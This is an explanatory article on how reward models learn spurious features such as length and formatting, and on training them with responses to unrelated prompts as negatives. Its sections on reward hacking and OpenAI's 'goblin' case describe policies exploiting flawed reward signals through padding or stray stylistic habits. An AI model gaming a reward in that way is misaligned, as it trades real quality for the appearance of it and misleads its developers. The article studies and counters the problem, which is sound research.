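# Training reward models with unrelated responses as negatives, and what this does to spurious features

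## What does a reward model learn, and what is a spurious feature?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, or picks the better of two, after training on human or AI preferences. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of a human judge because their training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires judgments on far more responses than people could read. But preference data contain shortcuts. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer, a model can match most of their choices by favouring long answers, whatever the prompt asked for. One remedy is to add training pairs in which the rejected response is unrelated, meaning it was written for a different prompt in the dataset. If the prompt is about bread, a mediocre answer about bread should beat a long, well-formatted answer about tax law, and a model that only measures length and formatting will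 get that pair wrong.

### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which people see a prompt with two responses and pick one, sometimes marking on a scale how much better it is.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) write its score as r(x, y) = W·h(x, y). Here h(x, y) is the network's final hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from the prompt x and the response y. W is the projection head, a single column of weights that turns that list into one number.

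People supply choices and not scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952, makes the probability of preferring one response the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network so that the labelled choices become as probable as possible. For each pair this means pushing down the loss

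loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the labelled choice a probability of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a model that has learned something should have an average loss below 0.69.

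Hong and colleagues also work out how a single pair changes the projection head. The head moves along the difference between the two hidden states, h(x, y_chosen) − h(x, y_rejected), by an amount proportional to the probability the model gives to the rejected response being better (0.18 in the example, 0.82 with the scores swapped). This update doesn't distinguish a difference in quality from a difference in length. Any difference between chosen and rejected responses that shows up in the hidden state moves the weights in its direction. Because both responses answer the same prompt, any amount the model adds to the score of every response to that prompt cancels out and doesn't affect the loss.

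Some reward models compare two responses instead of scoring each one separately. A pairwise ranking model takes in the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, and outputs one of the two letters. The probability that it outputs "A" is its estimate of the probability that response A is better. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) uses such a model and randomly flips the order of the responses in training so that the model cannot learn to favour a position. A pairwise model can express everything a Bradley–Terry model can, as well as circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X), which no single list of scores can represent. However, ranking many responses this way takes many comparisons.

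### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post about a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew, describes the process. The language model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Its usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model). The penalty limits how far the policy drifts toward text that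 scores well but reads badly, but doesn't fully prevent it.

Developers can also skip reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the penalised objective just given. Its best possible policy has a closed form:

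π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the Z(x) terms cancel, because they depend only on the prompt. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

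loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one.

DPO needs no reward model if people have already labelled the pairs. But developers often want new pairs made from the policy's own responses, and they use a reward model to label those. Liu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model, compared all ten possible pairs with their reward model, and trained on the best and worst of the five. A reward model that favours length will therefore produce many DPO pairs in which the longer response is labelled as better, and this passes its error to the policy even without reinforcement learning.

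### Spurious features

A spurious feature is a property of a response that is correlated with being chosen in the training data but does not make the response better. Liu and colleagues call such a property an artifact, and their example, the standard one, is length. If 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% training accuracy just by counting tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) and scoring the longer response higher, regardless of what either response says.

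A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using length alone. If the longer response is chosen in 80% of pairs, a model whose only information is which response is longer minimizes its loss by giving that response a bonus of log 4 ≈ 1.39 points, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. The average loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The reduction is smaller in the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, where about 60% of the chosen responses were longer. The best bonus for that split is about 0.41 points, and it lowers the loss only to 0.67. Length is a weak signal on any one pair, but it is easy to compute, present in every kind of prompt, and available from the first step of training.

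Length is the most studied of these features, but Liu and colleagues list others, such as bold type, bullet points and stock openings like "Sure, here is the response:". All of these depend on the response alone and not on the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead separates causal from spurious attributes by their stability. Causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine how good an answer is to a given query, and would still do so if different people wrote and labelled the answers. Spurious attributes correlate with the labels or the query, but the correlation could vanish if the data were collected again. This definition is wider because it also covers features that correlate with the labels only on certain kinds of prompt, such as code blocks on programming questions, which don't fit a description of spurious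 features as independent of the prompt.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the prompt. A longer answer to a request for a detailed travel plan may well be longer because it contains more of what the user wanted, but an answer of that length to "name a colour" is padded.

Some of the correlations come from annotators, and AI annotators have their own biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) lengthened 23 answers containing numbered lists by adding a reworded copy of each list before the original, which added no information. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models are old, and the gap suggests that stronger judges resist this trick better, but older preference datasets still contain labels from older judges.

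### Reward hacking

A spurious feature does limited harm while the reward model only grades responses like those in its training data. The harm grows once a policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score. The token-counting model above gives a padded copy of an answer four-to-one odds over the original, so padding reliably increases reward, and reinforcement learning tends to teach the policy to pad. This is called reward hacking, where the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of answering better. Best-of-N has a milder form of the same problem, since a larger N gives more chances to draw a response that the reward model overrates.

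OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of a reward signal favoring a spurious feature. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Mentions of these creatures increased further with later models. OpenAI found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. It then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal built to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

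The habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied. As mentions rose in training samples with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful outputs, some of which contained the habit, and model-written outputs went back into the supervised fine-tuning data, making the next model more prone to it. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still showed the habit.

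OpenAI refers to a "reward signal" but does not say whether it was trained on preference pairs, so the case is evidence about optimising against a flawed reward, not about Bradley–Terry training in particular. The audit also leaves some doubt about whether the signal responded to the word "goblin" itself. Outputs with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, so the signal may have been rewarding a style it was meant to favour. Either explanation would have the same effect on the policy. Nobody had thought to list "goblin" as a feature to control, and any remedy that needs such a list faces this practical difficulty.

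### Negative sampling

The use of unrelated responses as negatives comes from an older technique. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, can be trained by having a model distinguish words that occur near a given word from randomly drawn words, called negative samples. Contrastive learning extends this to whole items, for instance by training a model to match a photograph with its own caption and not with the captions of other photographs in the batch. RRM, the "robust reward model" of Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to preference pairs, using responses to other prompts as the negatives.

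### The tests

Experiments on this method repeatedly use five tests. Three evaluate the reward model directly, and two evaluate a policy trained or selected using it.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a verified better and worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher (50% by chance). Its Chat category pairs thorough answers with plainly weaker ones. Safety tests whether the model prefers refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain an alarming word. Reasoning pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference math solutions with wrong ones. Chat Hard consists of trick questions and subtly different instructions. It is the most relevant category here because about half of its 456 pairs use an answer to a similar but different prompt as the losing response, so a reward model that neglects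 the prompt has little basis for identifying the better response in those pairs.

reWordBench uses the same items in altered form. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, apply 28 transformations that should leave the ranking alone, such as paraphrases, typos and stray quotation marks, and measure how far accuracy drops. One of them exposed a spurious feature in RewardBench itself. In every mathematics pair the chosen response gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected one gives it under an "# Answer" header. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of a reward model could fall from above 95% to 73%.

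*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Outside the ties domain, the reward model must pick the one right response among four, so chance is 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The focus domain tests whether models can detect off-topic responses, again made by slightly rewriting the prompt. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. The leading reward models could by then detect nearly all off-topic responses, but they still often missed failures to obey a detailed constraint.

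MT-Bench tests policies on 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and GPT-4 grades the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They also found that it accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials when it had no reference solution.

AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 Turbo compare the policy's responses to 805 instructions with its own, and reports how often the policy wins. A model can easily inflate this win rate by writing longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) moved one GPT-4 model from 22.9% to 64.3% by telling it to be detailed instead of concise. To control for length, they fit a logistic regression to GPT-4 Turbo's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the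 difficulty of the instruction, then recompute the win rate with the length term set to zero. With this correction, the same change of prompt moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is only partial. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone shifted one model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

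MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 are dated because both use GPT-4 models from 2023 as judges, and AlpacaEval 2 also uses one as the opponent. The original RewardBench is dated too. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had come to correlate with worse results after RLHF. Researchers still report it, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does alongside RewardBench 2, which is the better guide to current models. The older tests are still useful for comparing two reward models that share a base model and differ only in their training pairs, but absolute scores on them are not very informative.

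## Do reward models trained the usual way read the prompt?

The standard loss doesn't require a reward model to read the prompt. If each response occurs in just one training pair, a large network s(y) whose only input is the response could memorize the data, giving every chosen response a score of 5 and every rejected one a score of −5. The loss would then be log(1 + e^(−10)) ≈ 0.00005 per pair, close to its lower bound of zero. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about real preference data, where different prompts rarely share a pair of responses.

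A model that scores responses without reading the prompt can do well even on new pairs, where memorized scores are useless. Both responses in a pair are usually attempts at the same request. If the prompt is about bread, both answers are about bread. They often differ in accuracy, fluency, length or layout, and a model can judge much of this without the prompt. High accuracy on held-out pairs therefore doesn't show that a reward model uses the prompt.

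A reward model that ignores the prompt cannot correctly fit data in which the same two responses appear under two prompts with opposite labels. It has to give the first response the same probability of winning under both prompts, and its average loss is lowest when that probability is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary preference datasets contain hardly any such reversals.

Still, a reward model may use the prompt even if its loss doesn't require it to. It starts out as a language model, which has already learned to continue a text in keeping with what came before. *GRAM* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because standard pretraining and fine-tuning don't cover how inputs and responses correspond. It adds a first training stage in which the model learns to write two responses to each input. But instruction tuning already trains models to write a response to an input, so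 a reward model should begin with some of this knowledge. Experiments are needed to show how much of it affects the scores.

### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on pairs from two of the datasets used to train it. For each pair they computed the reward gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. They then replaced the real prompt with prompts drawn at random from the dataset and recomputed the gap. The gaps under random prompts still centred near their original values. For example, if one answer to a question about bread scored two points higher than another, it would still score about two points higher, on average, when both were paired with questions about tax law or football.

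Some of that persistence is reasonable, since a fluent answer is better than a garbled one whatever the question. But an answer often wins because it does what the user asked, and that advantage should disappear when the request changes. The test covers only one model, and it uses pairs from the training data, where memorized labels could produce the same result.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

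To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

The prompt-free reward, r_free, depends only on the response. The prompt-related reward, r_related, is the rest of the reward and depends on both the prompt and the response.

Averaging a response's score over many prompts can give a badly wrong estimate of the prompt-free part, because scores under different prompts have no common scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores under the same prompt are meaningful. Suppose response 1 scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the others, while response 2 scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the others. Response 1 averages 1,000 and response 2 averages 0.999, although response 2 wins on 999 prompts out of 1,000.

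Mao and colleagues therefore average probabilities instead. For two responses, the prompt-free gap is the number d that satisfies

E_x[σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − d)] = 1/2

where E_x is an average over prompts. Once d is subtracted, the model has no overall preference between the two responses. The left side falls as d rises, so a simple binary search finds the answer. If the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, and the two prompts have equal weight, then d = 2, because σ(1) and σ(−1) average to one half. The prompt-related gap is +1 under the first prompt and −1 under the second.

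The result depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, each prompt should be weighted by how likely it is to have led to these two responses. For most datasets nobody can compute that probability, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If the original prompt got all the weight, the whole gap would count as prompt-free by construction. The estimate is therefore better for comparing pairs, or stages of training, than for measuring what fraction of a score doesn't depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that real reward models may not split into a sum.

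They don't apply the method to pairwise ranking models such as RRM. They think giving these models both responses at once may reduce prompt-free preferences, but a bias towards one position makes the split hard to interpret.

### Two constructed datasets

Mao and colleagues also built two training sets from SHP, an open preference dataset, to see what happens when a shortcut is easy to learn. In the first, the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs. To the second, they added copies of existing pairs with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt has an extra sentence asking for a response that is either as long or as short as possible, whichever makes the originally rejected response the right choice. A score that depends only on the response can't fit both a pair and its reversed copy, but a model that uses the prompt can fit both by following the length instruction in the copy.

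The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, after ordinary Bradley–Terry training, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SHP pairs | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| 80% longer-chosen | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| With reversed copies | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |

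On the length-biased data, the prompt-free gap grew quickly during training for pairs in which the longer response won and fell for pairs in which the shorter one won, as expected if the model was learning a length shortcut. The prompt-related gap grew more slowly. The harm to RewardBench accuracy is less clear. The average is only 1.4 points below that of the model trained on the original pairs, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs, and accuracy on Reasoning is higher. Chat Hard accuracy is well below the 50% chance level in every row, so even after ordinary SHP training, this small model scores the wrong answer higher on most trick prompts.

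The reversed copies did more damage, lowering the average by 5.6 points, and the prompt-free part of the score came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting a length rule because it is easy to learn. Some of the drop may come from using part of the training on length instructions, which RewardBench hardly tests. Still, even though the data contained an explicit penalty for ignoring the prompt, the model trained the usual way didn't learn to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Mao and colleagues recovered most of the drop by postponing pairs with a large prompt-free gap.

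### Contrast Instructions

Older models also showed this problem. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Contrast Instructions, in which each item has two similar instructions with different correct responses. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the other asks for those in additive models. The items come from four datasets, covering StackExchange questions, translation, summarization and paraphrases of tweets. To find instructions that were close but not equivalent, Shen and colleagues kept pairs whose whole-instruction embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

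One measure, response consistency, is how often the model, given instruction A, scores response A above response B. The other, instruction consistency, is how often it scores response A higher under instruction A than under instruction B. Chance is 50% on both.

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, each fine-tuned on one of the four datasets, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. The human baseline, from three of the paper's authors voting on 100 items, was 82.8% and 81.7%. The same kind of reward model averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from these datasets, so it had learned to predict people's choices but could barely match responses to their instructions.

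The low instruction consistency is the weaker evidence, because Bradley–Terry training never compares scores across prompts and even a good reward model could do badly on that measure. Response consistency uses the same kind of comparison as training, and the summarization result is especially poor, at 47.7% against 78% for humans. Not all of these items require fine distinctions. In one, the first article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm and the second is about a couple who had a daughter through IVF, so matching the names would be enough to pick the right summary.

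Shen and colleagues proposed two fixes. ConvexDA makes five versions of each training pair by replacing words in the responses with synonyms, then trains on one whose embedding lies at the edge of the group. When the model scores a response, RewardFusion averages that score with those of very similar training examples. Together they raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%, still far from human performance. The small gain isn't surprising, since neither technique adds examples of a response that fails to match its prompt.

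The improvement in the final chatbot came from a different reward model, which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on StackExchange examples in the Contrast Instructions format. Each example paired the right response with the response to a similar instruction, which is close to using responses to other prompts as negatives. They then trained one chatbot with this reward model and another with a standard one, and asked people to compare their answers to 500 questions. People preferred the first chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the second's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. On MT-Bench, the first-turn score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 out of 10, and the multi-turn score from 2.39 to 3.18.

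Raters' usefulness score for the chatbot rose from 50.9% with the standard reward model to 57.8%, while its relevance score barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.2%. A policy can already stay on topic when reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty helps keep it on topic. A reward model that gives too little weight to the prompt may therefore do harm more by failing to reward answers that address the particular question than by sending the chatbot off topic.

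### Later tests

Results in mathematics are more mixed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect rather than on preference pairs. They sampled several solutions to each problem, had the reward model pick one, and measured how often the pick was correct. They then repeated this with the question removed from the reward model's input, and again with it replaced by another question. The figures are average percentages over four benchmarks.

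| Solutions and reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16, 1.5B reward model | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16, 7B reward model | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, best of 8, 8B reward model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

These reward models evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one, although Xu and colleagues conclude that they mainly check whether the solution is coherent and that people have overstated the role of understanding the question. A model that ignored the question would choose just as well with the wrong one, but in the last two rows the wrong question removes nearly all of the benefit of selection, or more than all of it. Removing the question does little harm, at least for the stronger solver. A worked solution usually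 repeats the quantities in the problem, so a reward model can recover much of a missing question from the solution, whereas a wrong question contradicts it. Xu and colleagues also found that putting random numbers into the question changed the scores more than swapping the whole question did.

Preference-trained models can also respond to the prompt. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score the same kinds of answers with and without an instruction not to use a "math book". Without the instruction, correct answers scored highly whether or not they acknowledged using the book, but with it, the acknowledgement affected the score.

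Finer differences between prompts remain difficult for reward models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) took 1,097 tasks and had language models write four responses to each in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual. Models then wrote four versions of each prompt, each making a different response the right one. One version might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each response is right for one version and wrong for the other three, so a scorer that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and picks the best of four 25% of the time.

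The best scores among 24 reward models were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking one of four. Both are well above the prompt-blind scores but leave many errors. A DPO-trained policy used as a reward model scored only 55.38% on pairs, while an explicit reward model with the same backbone scored 62.68%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so some of the errors may come from labels that people would dispute. Even so, the results suggest that good reward models use the prompt to some extent but often miss a change in what the user wants from the answer.

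### Predicting the choice from the response alone

A more direct test would be to train a second reward model on the same pairs with the prompts deleted. The closer its accuracy came to the ordinary model's, the less there would be to gain from using the prompt.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding down into a small number of active features, to find properties that people can name and that predict which response annotators choose. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten such concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six widely studied datasets. One of these concepts was writing several paragraphs with headers.

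That shows how well a model could predict the choices in the data from a few response features, not what any particular reward model learned. Those features aren't necessarily spurious. Headers may predict the choice in a dataset because many of its users asked for things that are easier to read with headers. A predictor given only the responses can't distinguish this from a preference for headers on every answer.

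### When the prompt should not matter

Some prompt-free preferences are correct. Garbled grammar and usable instructions for building a weapon make an answer worse under almost any prompt. A reward model should apply these preferences to prompts it has never seen. A large prompt-free gap is therefore not always a fault, although Mao and colleagues treat it as a sign of prejudice.

People's reasons for preferring one response over another seem to recur across subjects. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes 21 categories of preference that hold across topics. When 50 raters explained choices between responses from Chatbot Arena, they chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. But even when a category such as clarity or brevity applies across topics, the answer that satisfies it can differ from prompt to prompt.

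Preferences that hold across prompts can also be specific to one audience. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while annotators of the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disfavour them. It would be appropriate for a reward model trained on Reddit votes to favour jokes when it serves Reddit users, but not when it scores medical advice.

Safety needs some preferences that depend on the prompt and some that don't. Toxic content is bad under nearly every prompt, but whether a refusal is right depends on whether the request is dangerous. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to score refusals lower whatever the prompt, which would be worth correcting. But a correction that weakened every preference that doesn't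 depend on the prompt would also weaken any penalty on toxic content that the model had learned from other data, and could leave it less safe.

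## How are responses to other prompts turned into training pairs?

Ordinary preference datasets contain few pairs that a reward model can get right only by using the prompt. RRM creates more of them by moving responses from one prompt to another. Nobody has to label the new pairs, because the label follows from which prompt each response came with, and no language model has to generate new responses. Liu and colleagues match examples by randomly shuffling the dataset, whereas Shen and colleagues had to find similar instructions to build Contrast Instructions.

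### From one pair to fifteen

Liu and colleagues make two shuffled copies of the list of preference pairs and line them up with the original. Each prompt then has six responses, its own chosen and rejected responses plus those of two random examples. A shuffle may match an example with itself, but on average this happens only once per shuffle, however long the list is.

Six responses form 15 pairs. All 15 could go under any of the three prompts, for a total of 45 combinations, but Liu and colleagues keep only those under the first prompt. The other two prompts get their own turn in that position, with new partners. Three rules supply the labels:

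- If both responses came with the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one of them came with the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither did, the pair is a tie.

Under the second rule, even a rejected response ranks above an unrelated one. Liu and colleagues assume the rejected response is still an acceptable answer, since a language model usually wrote it for the prompt.

Here are three invented examples, with the egg prompt first and the other two as its random partners.

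| | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | How long do I boil an egg? | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one. | Until it's done. |
| Sky | Why is the sky blue? | Air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky. | It reflects the sea. |
| Cat | Name my grey cat. | Pebble. | Rover, a classic name for a loyal dog. |

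The egg prompt then has these 15 pairs. The target is the probability that the model should give to the first response being better.

| Pair | First response | Second response | Label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, chosen | Egg, rejected | First wins (original pair) | 1 |
| 2 | Egg, chosen | Sky, chosen | First wins | 1 |
| 3 | Egg, chosen | Sky, rejected | First wins | 1 |
| 4 | Egg, chosen | Cat, chosen | First wins | 1 |
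| 5 | Egg, chosen | Cat, rejected | First wins | 1 |
| 6 | Egg, rejected | Sky, chosen | First wins | 1 |
| 7 | Egg, rejected | Sky, rejected | First wins | 1 |
| 8 | Egg, rejected | Cat, chosen | First wins | 1 |
| 9 | Egg, rejected | Cat, rejected | First wins | 1 |
| 10 | Sky, chosen | Sky, rejected | Tie | 0.5 |
| 11 | Sky, chosen | Cat, chosen | Tie | 0.5 |
| 12 | Sky, chosen | Cat, rejected | Tie | 0.5 |
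| 13 | Sky, rejected | Cat, chosen | Tie | 0.5 |
| 14 | Sky, rejected | Cat, rejected | Tie | 0.5 |
| 15 | Cat, chosen | Cat, rejected | Tie | 0.5 |

Pairs 2 to 9 are the contrastive negatives, and pairs 10 to 15 are the tie pairs. In pair 6, "Until it's done" is a poor answer, but it ranks above the accurate and much more informative explanation of the sky because it is about the egg. Pair 10 is a tie even though one explanation of the sky's colour is true and the other is false, because neither helps with boiling an egg.

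With m shuffles, each prompt has 4m contrastive negatives and m(2m − 1) ties, so extra shuffles add ties faster than negatives. One shuffle gives four negatives and one tie, while three give 12 negatives and 15 ties.

Letting rejected responses win also keeps the new pairs balanced. Over the whole dataset, each response wins four contrastive pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Any property of the response alone, such as length or bold type, is therefore equally common among the winners and the losers. If only chosen responses could win, each chosen response would win four pairs and lose two, while each rejected response would win none and lose two. The features that chosen responses tend to have would then correlate with winning again.

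Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling rules can produce bad labels where safety is concerned. If the rejected response to a dangerous request is a set of working instructions, four of the new pairs train the model to prefer those instructions to harmless text. Labelling a safe and an unsafe response as a tie is also wrong if the unsafe one would be unacceptable under any prompt. The training data include 26,874 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, so they probably led to some bad labels of this kind. Liu and colleagues suggest dropping pairs whose winner scores badly on a separate safety model, or having an AI check the new pairs against written rules, but they leave both for later work.

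### The loss for a tie

The original pairs and the contrastive negatives need nothing beyond the ordinary loss for a preference pair. For ties, Liu and colleagues give the target probability of 0.5 but don't write out a loss. Srivastava and colleagues, whose method Crome also uses ties, do so for a model that scores each response. With Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), the loss is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

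This is the average of two ordinary losses, one with the first response as the winner and one with the second. Its minimum is log 2 ≈ 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so unlike the ordinary loss it can't approach zero. A gap of 1.5 points in either direction raises it to 0.95, and a gap of 4 points raises it to 2.02.

Srivastava and colleagues' printed equation subtracts this term from the total loss, which taken literally would reward the model for pushing tied responses apart. But they write that training should bring Δ close to zero, so the term has to be added. They give ties the same weight as other pairs.

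Both kinds of label fit into a single formula, in which p is the target from the table:

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, the model's probability minus the target. Training on a contrastive negative therefore always raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, but by less as the model's probability for the correct order rises. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, whichever response is ahead.

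Liu and colleagues' own model is a pairwise ranking model, which doesn't score each response separately. Its probability of answering "A" replaces σ(Δ), and the rest is the same. Labelling each tie "A" or "B" by coin toss would also work, since the loss is the same on average.

### The filter

Creating fourteen new pairs for each of the 700,000 originals would add 9.8 million pairs, and Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy for the model to learn much from. Their dataset mixes eight sources, ranging from Reddit answers to worked reasoning problems. Based on the sizes they list, about three quarters of randomly chosen partner examples would come from a different source than the prompt, so the wrong response would often be a different kind of text.

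They therefore first train an ordinary reward model on the original pairs. They run it on a random half of the new pairs, about 4.9 million, and keep a pair only if the model's probability is at least 0.2 away from the target. This leaves about 1.7 million pairs, or 35% of those checked. They train RRM on these and the original pairs, 2.4 million examples in total.

Suppose the ordinary reward model has learned to favor long responses. In pair 4, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one" is both on topic and longer than "Pebble", so the model might give it a probability of 0.97. That is 0.03 from the target, so the filter drops the pair. In pair 6, the on-topic response is the shorter one. The model might give "Until it's done" a probability of 0.4 against the long explanation of the sky, which is 0.6 from the target, so the filter keeps the pair.

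In general, a contrastive negative survives if the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.8 or less, so some survivors are pairs that the model ranked correctly with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. A tie survives if the model gives either response a probability of at least 0.7. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the 1.7 million survivors are ties.

The distance that the filter measures is also the size of the derivative above, so a pair that the filter drops would have changed the ordinary model's scores very little. Dropping it also has little effect on the second model if that model learns in a similar way. This is only an approximation, because the second model starts again from Gemma-2-9b-it and might have learned something early in training from pairs that were easy for the ordinary model by the end of its training.

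The filter also changes what a reward model learns from the data. Before filtering, the longer response wins about as often as the shorter one in pairs with contrastive negatives. A reward model biased towards long responses makes most of its mistakes when the unrelated response is longer, so the filter tends to keep pairs in which the shorter response wins. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that chosen responses are longer on average than rejected ones in the original data, but slightly shorter in the RRM data. Adding balanced pairs could have weakened the original preference for longer responses but not reversed it, so the reversal must come from the filter. The filter doesn't use length directly, so the same thing should happen with any other feature that misleads the first model often enough.

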